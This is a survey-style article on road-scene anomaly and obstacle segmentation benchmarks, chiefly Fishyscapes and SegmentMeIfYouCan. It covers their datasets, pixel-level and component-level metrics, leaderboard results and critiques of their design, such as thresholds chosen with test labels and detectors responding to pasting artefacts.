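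Fishyscapes Lost and Found is the set of real images. The organisers removed the sequences with children and bicycles, dropped frames without obstacles, and labelled at least every sixth remaining frame. This gave 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images, with the two groups taken from separate locations. Papers disagree about how much these scenes differ from the training data, Cityscapes. Blum and colleagues call the scenery "very different" because it consists of small residential streets, industrial areas and large parking lots. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) calls the environments similar and collects new images to get more varied road surfaces.

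All three sets exclude some pixels from scoring. Cityscapes has a "void" label for anything that fits none of its categories, such as street lights, mountains, movable bins and the backs of signs. These things have no category of their own but appear in the training images, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag them. The organisers ignored void pixels in the background, so flagging a street light does not affect a detector's score.

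### Hidden images and submitted code

If both the normal images A and the anomalous images B are public, a detector could score well because it separates A from everything else, or because somebody trained it to separate A from B. Blum and colleagues argue that you can't tell which from the score alone, and that only the first would be progress.

The organisers therefore kept the test images private. Entrants submitted a program, which the organisers ran on their own machines. The public validation set for Static has 30 images, and none of its objects appear in the 1,000 test images, so entrants could use it to check their settings but could learn little from it. Entrants also had to declare whether they had trained on any outliers, and the organisers checked this against their publications.

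Even when the test images are hidden, a fixed test set can gradually favour methods that happen to suit its objects. The organisers kept the submitted programs, so they could rerun old entries on each new web set, whose objects were collected after those entries came in. A method that had only adapted to the fixed set's objects, such as sheep and sofas, should then do worse.

### What the first entries did

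Fishyscapes ranks methods by AP and also reports FPR95, with anomalous pixels as the positive class. The first entries belong to five families.

The simplest methods used the softmax output at each pixel, either the top probability or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the categories. The organisers dropped ODIN after early trials because its temperature scaling made little difference and its image perturbation needed too much memory with a network of this size.

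Bayesian DeepLab runs the same network $T$ times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the answers disagree:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p^t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p^t)$$

Here $p^t$ is the list of category probabilities from run $t$, and $H$ is the entropy. If every run gives road 50% and sidewalk 50%, the runs match and $I$ is zero. If half the runs give road 100% and the other half give sidewalk 100%, the average is the same, but $I$ is one bit. $I$ is meant to separate ambiguous pixels, as in the first case, from unfamiliar ones, as in the second.

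Another family of methods measures how unusual a pixel's features are. Nearest-neighbour search is slow because one layer produces more than 10,000 feature vectors per image, and each needs its own search. Blum and colleagues instead trained a generative model on the features, which are simpler to model than whole images. The model was of the same broad type as Glow. They combined several layers, either by keeping the score from the layer where the features look most normal or by using anomalies in the validation data to weight the layers.

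Image resynthesis generates a street scene from the segmentation network's label map. If the network has labelled a crate as road, the generator draws road there, and the crate shows up as a difference between the original image and the generated one. SynBoost, the detector from *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, feeds both images and several uncertainty maps into another network that learns which differences indicate anomalies.

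The last family of methods trains on outliers. Three baselines use void pixels as stand-ins for anomalies. One trains the network to make high-entropy predictions on them, another treats void as an extra class, and the third, Dirichlet DeepLab, outputs a distribution over class probabilities that should be wide for unfamiliar pixels. The outlier head, an outside submission, adds a second output to the network and trains it on normal and anomalous data together.

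The table gives results in percent. They come from Blum and colleagues, except those for resynthesis, SynBoost and the outlier head, which come from the SynBoost paper. That paper used the leaderboard of November 2020. Mean IoU measures ordinary segmentation on Cityscapes. It is the overlap of predicted and true pixels divided by their union, averaged over categories.

| Detector | Real: AP | Real: FPR95 | Pasted: AP | Pasted: FPR95 | Mean IoU |
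|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.3 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 |
| Top softmax probability | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 39.8 | 80.3 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 44.8 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 80.3 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 9.8 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 15.5 | 73.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.5 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 80.3 |
| Feature density, most normal layer | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 80.3 |
| Feature density, weighted layers | 4.7 | 24.4 | 57.2 | 13.4 | 80.3 |
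| Image resynthesis | 5.7 | 48.1 | 29.6 | 27.1 | 83.5 |
| SynBoost | 43.2 | 15.8 | 72.6 | 18.8 | 83.5 |
| High entropy on void | 1.7 | 30.6 | 27.5 | 23.6 | 79.0 |
| Void as extra category | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 70.4 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 84.6 | 70.5 |
| Outlier head | 30.9 | 22.2 | 84.0 | 10.3 | 77.3 |

Softmax confidence, the standard baseline on small images, was close to useless on the real set. Even at SynBoost's false alarm rate of 15.8%, only about 2% of the flagged pixels would belong to an obstacle. Blum and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no method they had tested was accurate enough for safety-critical use. (Scores on Fishyscapes have risen a great deal since.)

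In the 2019 results, methods trained on outliers performed about as well as methods that were not. By December 2020, after outside submissions had been added, the organisers concluded that training on outliers consistently gave better results. SynBoost partly follows this approach, since its comparison network trains on void objects marked as anomalies. In an ablation, adding those examples raised its AP on real obstacles from 15% to 39%, and adding the uncertainty maps raised it to 58%.

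Most of the methods that were better at finding anomalies in the first round also made the network worse at segmenting ordinary scenes. Making void a category lowered mean IoU by ten points, and Bayesian DeepLab lost 6.5, though it also used a smaller network. Blum and colleagues saw a trade-off between the two tasks. SynBoost avoids it by working on top of a finished network and leaving that network unchanged, but this adds running time, which matters in a moving car. Three of SynBoost's four authors were Fishyscapes organisers, so the hidden test set was a weaker safeguard for them than for outsiders.

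### Pasted and real objects give different rankings

On pasted objects, the outlier head had the highest AP by a wide margin, at 84.0%, while Dirichlet DeepLab had a mediocre 31.3%. On real obstacles, Dirichlet DeepLab was slightly ahead of the outlier head, at 34.3% to 30.9%. The feature-density detector that keeps the most normal layer had twice the AP of Dirichlet DeepLab on pasted objects but only an eighth of it on real obstacles. SynBoost was the only method in the top two on both sets.

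The general drop in AP from pasted to real objects overstates the decline in performance, because real obstacles are small and fill far fewer pixels. Softmax entropy falls from 15.4% to 2.9% AP, but it is about six times better than guessing on the pasted set and ten times better on the real one. FPR95 does not depend on how rare the anomalies are, and it rises only slightly for softmax entropy (39.8% to 44.8%) but much more for Bayesian DeepLab (15.5% to 38.5%), where higher is worse.

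The ranking of the methods is harder to explain away. Blum and colleagues noticed that the network with void as a category raised many false alarms in places that looked unlike Cityscapes. They first took Dirichlet DeepLab's result on real obstacles as a sign that it could tell unknown objects from unfamiliar scenery. Later, its scores on successive web sets were erratic, and they suspected that it had overfitted to particular kinds of object. Overfitting seems more likely to me than the first explanation alone, given Dirichlet DeepLab's FPR95 of 84.6% on pasted objects.

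### The objection to pasted anomalies

Outlier exposure for road scenes often trains a detector on objects cut from general photo collections and pasted into Cityscapes images. A test on pasted objects then closely resembles the training data. The detector may have seen the same kinds of animal and furniture, and may have learned to notice cut edges, missing shadows or odd colours that no real obstacle has.

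The web sets revealed a similar problem in detectors that had not trained on pasted objects. When the organisers improved the blending between March and June 2019, the AP of the feature-density detector that uses the score from the most normal layer fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. Softmax entropy stayed at about 24%, and the network with void as a category rose from 52.9% to 56.8%. New objects alone were unlikely to affect one family of detectors so selectively, and the organisers concluded that feature-based methods had been detecting traces of the pasting. The same detector's 62.1% on Static may be inflated for the same reason.

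In January 2020 the organisers added a more direct check for detectors that react to pasting itself. They pasted a familiar object, such as a car, person or bus, into some web images in place of an anomaly. A detector that reacts to pasting would flag the familiar object and lose precision. Feature-based methods did not get worse after this change, which suggests that the better blending had already dealt with the problem.

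The outlier head still reached an AP of 64.0% on the web set of October 2020, so it can't have been detecting cut edges alone. But a detector could still pass this check by using odd positions or traces of recolouring, because the organisers placed the anomalies at random and adjusted their colours but did neither for the familiar objects, which came from Cityscapes itself. New web objects also test whether a method copes with new kinds of object, but they are pasted in the same way as the old ones.

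The real set is therefore the only full answer to the objection, and the outlier head's AP on it was 30.9%. Rarer and smaller obstacles explain part of the gap between that and 84.0%, but the head's false alarm rate also doubled. The real set had 275 images from a limited number of places, which made it a narrow basis for ranking methods. A team that included Blum built the next road benchmark, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), from real photographs.

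It is unclear whether the Fishyscapes server still accepts submissions, but the benchmark's real test images remain in use. RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) added labels for individual objects to those images and to the SegmentMeIfYouCan images. The contest page, CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024), lists no closing date.

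## 2021: SegmentMeIfYouCan and scoring by object

Chan and colleagues wanted SegmentMeIfYouCan to have much more variety than earlier road datasets. They objected that Fishyscapes and the street benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues had too few kinds of real anomaly and made up for it with synthetic images.

Chan and colleagues also found the labels of the real datasets inconsistent. In Lost and Found, children count as anomalies but other people do not. BDD-Anomaly, the real-image part of the benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, treats motorcycles, bicycles and trains as unknown. That works for a network trained on the rest of the same dataset, but not for one trained on Cityscapes, which includes all three as training classes. The size of Lost and Found could also be misleading, because it takes many frames from each video. Chan and colleagues show one sequence that contributes 18 test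 images, several of them nearly identical.

### An anomaly track and an obstacle track

For the anomaly track, the organisers collected 100 web photographs of street scenes, each from a different place, and called the set RoadAnomaly21. They took 32 from the older Road Anomaly dataset and added 68. In 59 images the only anomalies are animals, and in 23 they are unusual vehicles, such as a jet ski or a rickshaw. The objects can be anywhere in the picture and range in size from 122 to 883,319 pixels.

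The labels follow the 19 Cityscapes categories. Anything that fits one of them is normal, and an object of interest that fits none is an anomaly. Everything else, including ambiguous cases, is void and does not affect the score, as in Fishyscapes. In *Segment Me If You Can*, Chan, Lis and colleagues give the example of a horse-drawn carriage. The carriage and its horses are anomalous, while the gaps in the carriage and the parasols and chair behind it are void. At least three people reviewed each image.

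Some categories have no clear boundary, though. A van might count as a car or as something new, and people can reasonably disagree about a rickshaw. The obstacle track avoids this problem because the task is only to determine whether a patch of ground is drivable. Its dataset, RoadObstacle21, has 327 images. The organisers took 222 of them for the benchmark and 105 for earlier work. They placed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany and photographed them from different distances. Only the road and the objects on it count towards the score. In principle an obstacle may belong to a known category, but the organisers chose objects that would also count as anomalies.

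SegmentMeIfYouCan also adapted Lost and Found to the obstacle task. The resulting dataset, LostAndFound-NoKnown, omits test images in which people or bicycles counted as obstacles, along with invalid annotations, which reduced the set from 1,203 images to 1,043. It keeps the original labels for road and obstacles, whereas the Fishyscapes version has new labels for the whole scene.

| | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound-NoKnown |
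|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 327 | 1,043 |
| Labelled anomalous regions | 262 | 388 | 1,709 |
| Kinds of object | 26 | 31 | 7 |
| Anomalous share of all pixels | 13.83% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Normal share of all pixels | 82.17% | 39.08% | 15.31% |
| AP of random guessing | 14.4% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Location | Worldwide | Switzerland, Germany | Germany |
| Test labels | Private | Private | Public |

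The figures for guessing can be calculated from the two rows of pixel shares, because void pixels are excluded. An AP of 20% is therefore poor on the anomaly track but far above chance on the obstacle track.

The datasets also differ in how closely they resemble Cityscapes, which most entrants train on. Shoeb and colleagues describe LostAndFound-NoKnown as matching Cityscapes in lighting, camera settings and location, and RoadObstacle21 as notably different. The RoadObstacle21 images show gravel, brick, cracked asphalt and wet roads reflecting the sun, all labelled as normal. A detector loses points for flagging these surfaces, so the dataset is partly a test of covariate shift. The organisers excluded another 85 images of night scenes and snowstorms from the main results because the shift was so large.

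Shoeb and colleagues left the older Road Anomaly set out of their survey because its camera angles and heights can be unrealistic for a car. The same objection probably applies to many of the web photographs in the anomaly track, which extends that set.

Entrants download the test images and submit predictions, which the organisers score against private labels. This is easier to run than Fishyscapes, where the images are private too, but less secure, because somebody could look through 100 photographs and adjust a method to suit them.

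### Scoring regions instead of pixels

The organisers wanted a score in which a small obstacle counts as much as a large one, so they treat each connected group of anomalous pixels as one component. Pixels that touch only at a corner count as connected.

For a labelled component $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all the predicted components that overlap it, taken together, and let $A(k)$ be the pixels of all the other labelled components. The adjusted intersection over union is

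$$\mathrm{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap\hat K(k)|}{|(k\cup\hat K(k))\setminus A(k)|}$$

For a predicted component $\hat k$, let $K(\hat k)$ be the labelled components that it overlaps. Its positive predictive value is the share of its pixels that really are anomalous:

$$\mathrm{PPV}(\hat k)=\frac{|\hat k\cap K(\hat k)|}{|\hat k|}$$

Suppose a prediction covers 80 pixels of a 100-pixel object and 20 pixels of road. The object and the prediction together cover 120 pixels, so sIoU is 80/120, or 0.67. The prediction covers 100 pixels, so PPV is 80/100, or 0.8.

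A threshold $\tau$ turns these values into counts. A labelled component is a true positive (TP) if its sIoU is above $\tau$ and a false negative (FN) otherwise. A predicted component is a false positive (FP) if its PPV is $\tau$ or lower. The counts combine into

$$F_1(\tau)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}(\tau)}{2\,\mathrm{TP}(\tau)+\mathrm{FN}(\tau)+\mathrm{FP}(\tau)}$$

and the final score averages this over eleven thresholds:

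$$\overline{F_1}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{\tau\in\{0.25,\,0.30,\,\dots,\,0.75\}}F_1(\tau)$$

In the example, an sIoU of 0.67 passes the nine thresholds up to 0.65 and fails at 0.70 and 0.75. The PPV of 0.8 passes all of them, so the prediction never counts as a false alarm. If this were the only object in the test, $F_1$ would be 1 at nine thresholds and 0 at two, for an average of 0.82.

Subtracting $A(k)$ matters when objects are close together. If one predicted region covers two 100-pixel boxes and the 10 pixels of road between them, ordinary intersection over union gives each box 100/210, or 0.48. Subtracting $A(k)$ raises each score to 100/110, or 0.91. Chan and colleagues argue that, for a car, locating anomalous areas matters more than counting the objects in them. For uses where the count matters, RWTH Aachen built OoDIS, which scores each object separately.

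In the first version of the benchmark, from April 2021, Chan and colleagues used sIoU to judge false positives as well as misses. A detector that marked only 20 pixels of a 100-pixel crate, all correctly, would have received both a miss and a false alarm. The later rule counts only the miss, which seems fairer.

Pixel and component scores can diverge widely when objects differ in size. Suppose a test set contains one 9,000-pixel animal and nine 100-pixel boxes. A detector that outlines the animal perfectly but misses every box has a pixel recall of 9,000/9,900, or 91%, though it finds only one object in ten. With no false alarms, its pixel-level $F_1$ is 95% and its component-level $F_1$ is 18%. A detector that finds all nine boxes but misses the animal, again with no false alarms, has a pixel recall of 9% and a component-level $F_1$ of 95%.

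The second detector isn't safe either, since hitting a cow is worse than hitting a box. Component scores stop large objects from dominating, but they don't measure danger. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) still adopted both the pixel and the component measures for its own anomaly benchmark, on the grounds that pixel measures handle small anomalies badly.

### The first leaderboard

Most detectors output a score for each pixel, but scoring by object requires regions. By default, the organisers turn the scores into regions using the threshold that gives a method its best pixel-level $F_1$ on the test set, then delete predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track or 50 on the obstacle track. Entrants may submit their own regions instead.

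Several of the first entries came from Fishyscapes, including dropout (the Bayesian DeepLab method), feature density and the network with void as an extra category. The ensemble measures disagreement as dropout does, but between separately trained networks. Road inpainting erases patches of road, fills them in from their surroundings and compares the result with the original. Maximized entropy applies outlier exposure to segmentation, using photographs from the general image dataset COCO that contain no Cityscapes categories.

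These are the results from Chan and colleagues, in percent:

| Detector | Anomaly: AP | Anomaly: FPR95 | Anomaly: mean F1 | Obstacle: AP | Obstacle: FPR95 | Obstacle: mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 28.0 | 72.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 71.7 | 6.0 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0 | 87.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Dropout | 28.9 | 69.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 50.6 | 1.0 |
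| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 |
| Void as extra category | 36.8 | 63.5 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Feature density | 37.5 | 70.8 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Road inpainting | – | – | – | 52.6 | 47.1 | 40.2 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 61.9 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 3.1 | 40.4 |
| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 54.2 |

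Maximized entropy scored best on every measure in the table. It was also among the fastest methods, taking about one second per image compared with 64 for Mahalanobis, and it lowered the network's mean IoU on Cityscapes by only one point. Even so, at an overlap threshold of 0.5 it found 147 of the 262 anomalies and 211 of the 388 obstacles, and produced 421 and 158 false regions respectively. As with SynBoost on Fishyscapes, some entrants were also organisers. Chan and Rottmann wrote the maximized entropy paper with one co-author, and Lis was first author on the resynthesis and inpainting papers.

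Chan and colleagues concluded that detectors designed for image classification do not work well on road scenes, and that methods based on Cityscapes statistics perform worse when the scenery changes. The clearest case is feature density, which found 144 obstacles at the 0.5 threshold but also produced 11,037 false regions. The researchers took the success of maximized entropy as a sign that training on sample outliers is important, and saw a lot of room for improvement.

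"SegmentMeIfYouCan" also cites the gap between pixel-level and component-level $F_1$ (77.4% and 34.5% for maximized entropy on the anomaly track) as evidence that component scores are needed. The gap alone is weak evidence because the two measures have different scales. Changes in ranking are more convincing. SynBoost beat road inpainting by almost 18 points of AP on the obstacle track, yet their component scores were nearly equal. On the anomaly track, SynBoost had a higher AP than image resynthesis but a lower mean $F_1$.

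Performance varied widely with the road surface. Chan and colleagues report an AP of 98.6% for maximized entropy on gravel but 43.2% on wet roads reflecting the sun. Road inpainting reached 93.5% on grey asphalt and 21.0% on a cracked road surrounded by snow. No method did well on every surface, and the methods often failed to detect even one pixel of a small obstacle.

The classification methods came much closer to the specialised ones on LostAndFound-NoKnown. Mahalanobis had an AP of 55.0% there, against 20.9% on RoadObstacle21, and Chan and colleagues concluded that their own datasets pose new challenges. Some of that difference arises because obstacles make up about two and a half times as large a share of the scored pixels on LostAndFound-NoKnown. FPR95 does not depend on that share. For Mahalanobis it was almost the same on both datasets (12.9% and 13.1%), and for MSP and ODIN it was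 about twice as high on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The mean $F_1$ of Mahalanobis, however, supports their conclusion, at 24.6% on LostAndFound-NoKnown against 5.5% on RoadObstacle21.

Component scores from different publications may not be directly comparable. For maximized entropy on the obstacle track, the 2021 paper reports a mean $F_1$ of 54.2%, but the survey by Shoeb and colleagues lists 48.5%, even though the average sIoU and PPV match. The survey also lists lower mean $F_1$ values for the other 2021 entries, with one small exception. A different method of averaging $F_1$ could explain this pattern, but the cause is unclear.

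Chan and colleagues warned against treating a good result as a safety guarantee. They considered their datasets far too small to represent every kind of anomaly.

### Scoring only the road

In 2025, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk criticised three of the benchmark's design choices. (Gottschalk is the third author of maximized entropy.) One was scoring only the road on RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown. A real car has no hand-drawn outline of the road, so another network has to find it. Shoeb and colleagues argue that once the road has been found, the task is only to separate foreground from background. Some entries, such as road inpainting, assume that the road area is known in advance.

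Every obstacle in RoadObstacle21 is also surrounded by road pixels. A system could therefore score well by segmenting the road accurately and reporting any holes in it, without recognising anything as unfamiliar. False alarms on pavements and buildings do not lower the score, even though they might make a car brake for no reason.

The case for the restriction is that objects on the road ahead are the ones a car is about to hit, and an obstacle is much easier to define than an anomaly. A hole-finding system might even be a good obstacle detector, but a high score on this track is weak evidence that a method recognises unknown objects in general. The anomaly track partly makes up for this by scoring the whole scene.

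### Deleting small regions

Shoeb and colleagues also object to the 50-pixel filter. Segmentation can pick out very small objects, but the filter discards those detections. It also hides a noisy detector's scattered false alarms.

Chan and colleagues write that they based the filter sizes on the smallest labelled components. But the smallest components listed in their appendix are 122 pixels on the anomaly track and 18 on the obstacle track. These are well below the filter limits of 500 and 50, so a detector could outline such an object perfectly and get no credit.

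Readers can check both complaints against the appendix, which also has results without the filter. With the filter off, no method found more than four additional obstacles out of 388 on the obstacle track at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The loss of small detections was therefore minor in 2021, but it could be larger for later methods that are better at finding small objects.

The complaint about false alarms holds up much better:

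| Obstacle track | False regions, filter on | False regions, filter off | Mean F1, filter on | Mean F1, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 158 | 758 | 54.2% | 30.3% |
| SynBoost | 363 | 1,432 | 40.4% | 19.2% |
| Road inpainting | 586 | 4,789 | 40.2% | 9.3% |

SynBoost and road inpainting look equally good with the filter on, but without it SynBoost scores twice as high.

Some filtering is still reasonable, because without it a single stray pixel counts as much as a false obstacle the size of a car. An engineer would probably remove such specks before using the output. On the anomaly track, switching off the filter raised the ensemble's false regions from 1,511 to more than 1.5 million, while most other methods hardly changed. A lower limit would keep more of the small objects, and the OoDIS instructions, *Submit Your Method*, set the limit at 10 pixels.

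### Choosing the threshold with the test labels

The default threshold is the most serious of the three problems. It is the threshold that works best on the test set, so finding it requires the test labels. A carmaker has no labels for the obstacles its cars will meet. According to Shoeb and colleagues, the procedure also hides how sensitive some detectors are to the threshold. If a method's useful scores lie in a narrow range, a slightly wrong threshold could make it fail on the road, but the benchmark always uses a good one.

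Detectors produce scores on different scales, so no fixed threshold would suit them all. The organisers therefore use a common rule to choose the best threshold for each, which treats them equally. Chan and colleagues tested how much the choice mattered by varying the threshold for six methods. Under the common rule, most were already close to their best mean $F_1$. The largest gaps were 2.8 points for maximized entropy on the anomaly track and 4.1 for MSP on the obstacle track.

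This doesn't answer the objection. The experiment compares a threshold chosen with test labels to the best possible threshold, also found with test labels. It doesn't estimate how much worse a method would score with a threshold set beforehand, such as one that accepts 95% of held-out normal pixels. The obstacle track's 30 public validation images are little help in setting such a threshold, because the organisers call them unrepresentative and advise against tuning on them.

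Relying on AP instead of component scores would avoid choosing a threshold in the benchmark, but any system that acts on a detector's output still needs one. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) uses component scores as its main comparison for this reason. Zhao (2024), in *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object*, proposes converting the anomaly scores into prompts for a segmentation model that then outlines whole objects, so that no pixel threshold is needed.

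The rules already let entrants submit finished regions, which is a fairer test because they have to choose a threshold without seeing the labels. But this is optional, so entrants who do it compete against methods whose thresholds the organisers have optimised on the test set.

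## 2021 to 2026: road scores rise and are tried in other weather and countries

Shoeb and colleagues collected results in 2025 for the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, where MSP has an AP of 15.7% and the best detector, RbA, has 95.1%. When set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, MSP wrongly flags one normal pixel in six, and RbA fewer than one in a thousand.

RbA dates from 2023, and the top score has barely moved since. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, list results on the private test labels, and the highest AP on the obstacle track is 95.3%, for a detector called MultiShiftSeg. The anomaly track left more room. Its best AP went from 85.5% for maximized entropy in 2021 to 96.6% for LARAD, the detector that Mu and her co-authors propose. (Their table gives RbA only 91.8% on the obstacle track. The two figures may belong to different versions of the detector.)

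Shoeb and colleagues call the current benchmarks saturated and ask for harder ones. To judge whether the detectors are as good as their scores imply, readers need to know why the scores rose and how the detectors perform on other roads.

### How the newer detectors work

Most of the leading entries fine-tune an already trained network on sample outliers, usually COCO objects pasted into Cityscapes images. For the pasted pixels, maximized entropy trains the network to spread probability evenly across the categories, while RbA and another detector, PEBAL, train it to output lower logits.

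Many also use a different kind of segmentation network. Older networks classify each pixel separately. Mask2Former, published in 2022, divides the picture into regions first, using about 100 learned vectors called queries. Query $i$ produces a mask $m_i$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a probability $p_i(k)$ that the masked region belongs to category $k$. It can also put probability on "none of these". The score of category $k$ at a pixel adds up the claims of all the queries:

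$$q_k(h,w)=\sum_i p_i(k)\,m_i(h,w)$$

Nayal (2023), in *RbA*, uses the fact that each query in a trained network tends to specialise in one category and reject everything else. An unknown object should then be a region that every query rejects, hence the name, "rejected by all". The score is

$$\mathrm{RbA}(h,w)=-\sum_{k}\tanh\big(q_k(h,w)\big)$$

Suppose one query gives its region a 95% probability of being road, and another gives its region a 95% probability of being sidewalk. On plain asphalt the road mask has a value of 0.98, so $q_{\text{road}}$ is 0.93 and the RbA score is −0.73. At the kerb each mask has a value of 0.5, and the two classes together give a score of −0.88. On a crate the road mask drops to 0.1 and no other mask covers the pixel, so the score is −0.09, by far the highest of the three.

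A score based only on the strongest category, $1-\max_k q_k$, would give 0.07 for the asphalt, 0.53 for the kerb and 0.91 for the crate, which would put the kerb about halfway between known and unknown. Every street scene has borders between known categories, so a detector that adds up the scores for all the categories avoids many false alarms.

Three other leading entries build on Mask2Former. Mask2Anomaly trains the network to separate the masks of known objects from those of sample outliers. EAM combines scores for whole regions with scores for single pixels, and UNO extends EAM with a query that learns to detect outliers.

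UEM takes a different route, through likelihood ratios. A density model of normal pixels gives a low value to anything rare, including rare kinds of road. UEM therefore compares two estimates for the features $f$ at a pixel, one fitted to sample outliers and one to normal data:

$$S(f)=\log\frac{p_{\text{out}}(f)}{p_{\text{in}}(f)}$$

Wet asphalt may be improbable under both distributions, in which case the ratio stays moderate. On the obstacle track, UEM reached an AP of 88.3% with generative models of the two distributions and 94.4% with discriminative models. Shoeb co-authored both the UEM paper and the survey.

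UEM uses features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on a very large image collection. These features worked better in UEM than those from CLIP or from a model trained with labels. PixOOD also uses DINOv2 and models how much the features vary within each known category. It is trained without outliers, yet its AP of 88.9% is higher than that of maximized entropy.

LR applies likelihood ratios to whole segments from SAM (Segment Anything Model), a network that outlines an object when given a prompt such as a point or a box. If no prompt falls on an object, SAM produces no mask for it. This probably explains LR's FPR95 of 100% on LostAndFound-NoKnown, because obstacles without a mask would rank below everything else.

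### Separating the causes

A leaderboard can't show which of these changes mattered, because each entry combines several. Shoeb and colleagues isolated outlier training by testing three scores on networks with the same design, a DINOv2 encoder with a standard decoder and a mean IoU of 83% on Cityscapes. Results are in percent:

| Score | Sample outliers | Obstacle track: AP | FPR95 | Mean F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AP | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
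|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | No | 42.7 | 4.3 | 21.9 | 60.2 | 12.9 | 41.3 |
| Softmax entropy | No | 42.7 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 36.9 | 14.9 | 30.4 |
| Maximized entropy | Yes | 81.5 | 1.0 | 38.9 | 85.4 | 1.2 | 58.8 |

Maximized entropy uses the same score as softmax entropy, so the difference between their results comes from training on outliers. This training raises AP by 39 points on the obstacle track and 49 points on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The two detectors trained without outliers have exactly the same AP on the obstacle track (42.73%), which looks like a copying error in one of the rows, but the gain on LostAndFound-NoKnown supports the same conclusion without relying on that number.

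*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment on pretraining by the winners of BRAVO, a contest in road segmentation. They compared two networks of the same size, one starting from DINOv2 and the other from a model trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Neither was trained on outliers, and the anomaly score was the network's plain confidence. Starting from DINOv2 raised AP from 30.0% to 58.9% and cut FPR95 from 38.6% to 20.2%. A larger DINOv2 model reached an AP of 76.7%, but the largest scored slightly lower, at 74.3%. Replacing its simple decoder with Mask2Former's raised AP to 84.1% and cut FPR95 from 15.3% to 4.5%.

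Outliers, pretraining and region-based segmentation each help a lot when tested separately, but their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. RbA without outliers already had an AP of 87.9% on the obstacle track, so training with outliers added only about seven points. It still cut FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%, a forty-fold reduction in false alarms.

Training on outliers can reduce accuracy in ordinary segmentation. Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 1.6 points of mean IoU for maximized entropy, 2.5 for RbA, and about two in the DINOv2 experiment. Nayal reports that fine-tuning RbA on outliers does not degrade performance on known categories. The disagreement may come from different training settings, but it is worth resolving because a car has to recognise pedestrians and lanes all the time and rarely meets lost cargo. UEM and LARAD avoid the loss by freezing the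 original network and training a separate part beside it.

RbA, UNO and EAM used a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car. Mu and colleagues list speeds of 5.5 images per second for RbA and 13.8 for LARAD, though on different graphics cards.

### Rankings change from one road dataset to the next

LostAndFound-NoKnown has the same task and the same scoring as the obstacle track, and its streets look more like the training data. A detector that had learned to find unknown objects on roads should do well on both. These are the figures from Shoeb and colleagues, in percent:

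| Detector | Sample outliers | Obstacle track: AP | FPR95 | Mean F1 | LostAndFound-NoKnown: AP | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| Feature density | No | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.3 | 61.7 | 10.4 | 27.6 |
| Maximized entropy | Yes | 85.1 | 0.75 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 9.7 | 49.9 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 87.1 | 0.24 | 50.7 | 78.7 | 2.1 | 52.3 |
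| PixOOD | No | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| LR | Yes | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |
| UEM | Yes | 94.4 | 0.10 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| RbA | Yes | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |

RbA's FPR95 rises from 0.08% to 22.57%. Its AP drops by 16 points, even though obstacles fill a larger share of the scored pixels on LostAndFound-NoKnown, which should make a high AP easier to reach. The masks may be one reason. If a query assigns an obstacle to a known category with high confidence, every pixel of that obstacle gets a low score, and a few such obstacles are enough to put more than 5% of the obstacle pixels at the bottom of the ranking.

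Feature density, by contrast, is nearly useless on the obstacle track, where the road surfaces are unfamiliar, but does reasonably well on LostAndFound-NoKnown. PixOOD, which was trained without outliers, has the highest AP in this table on that dataset.

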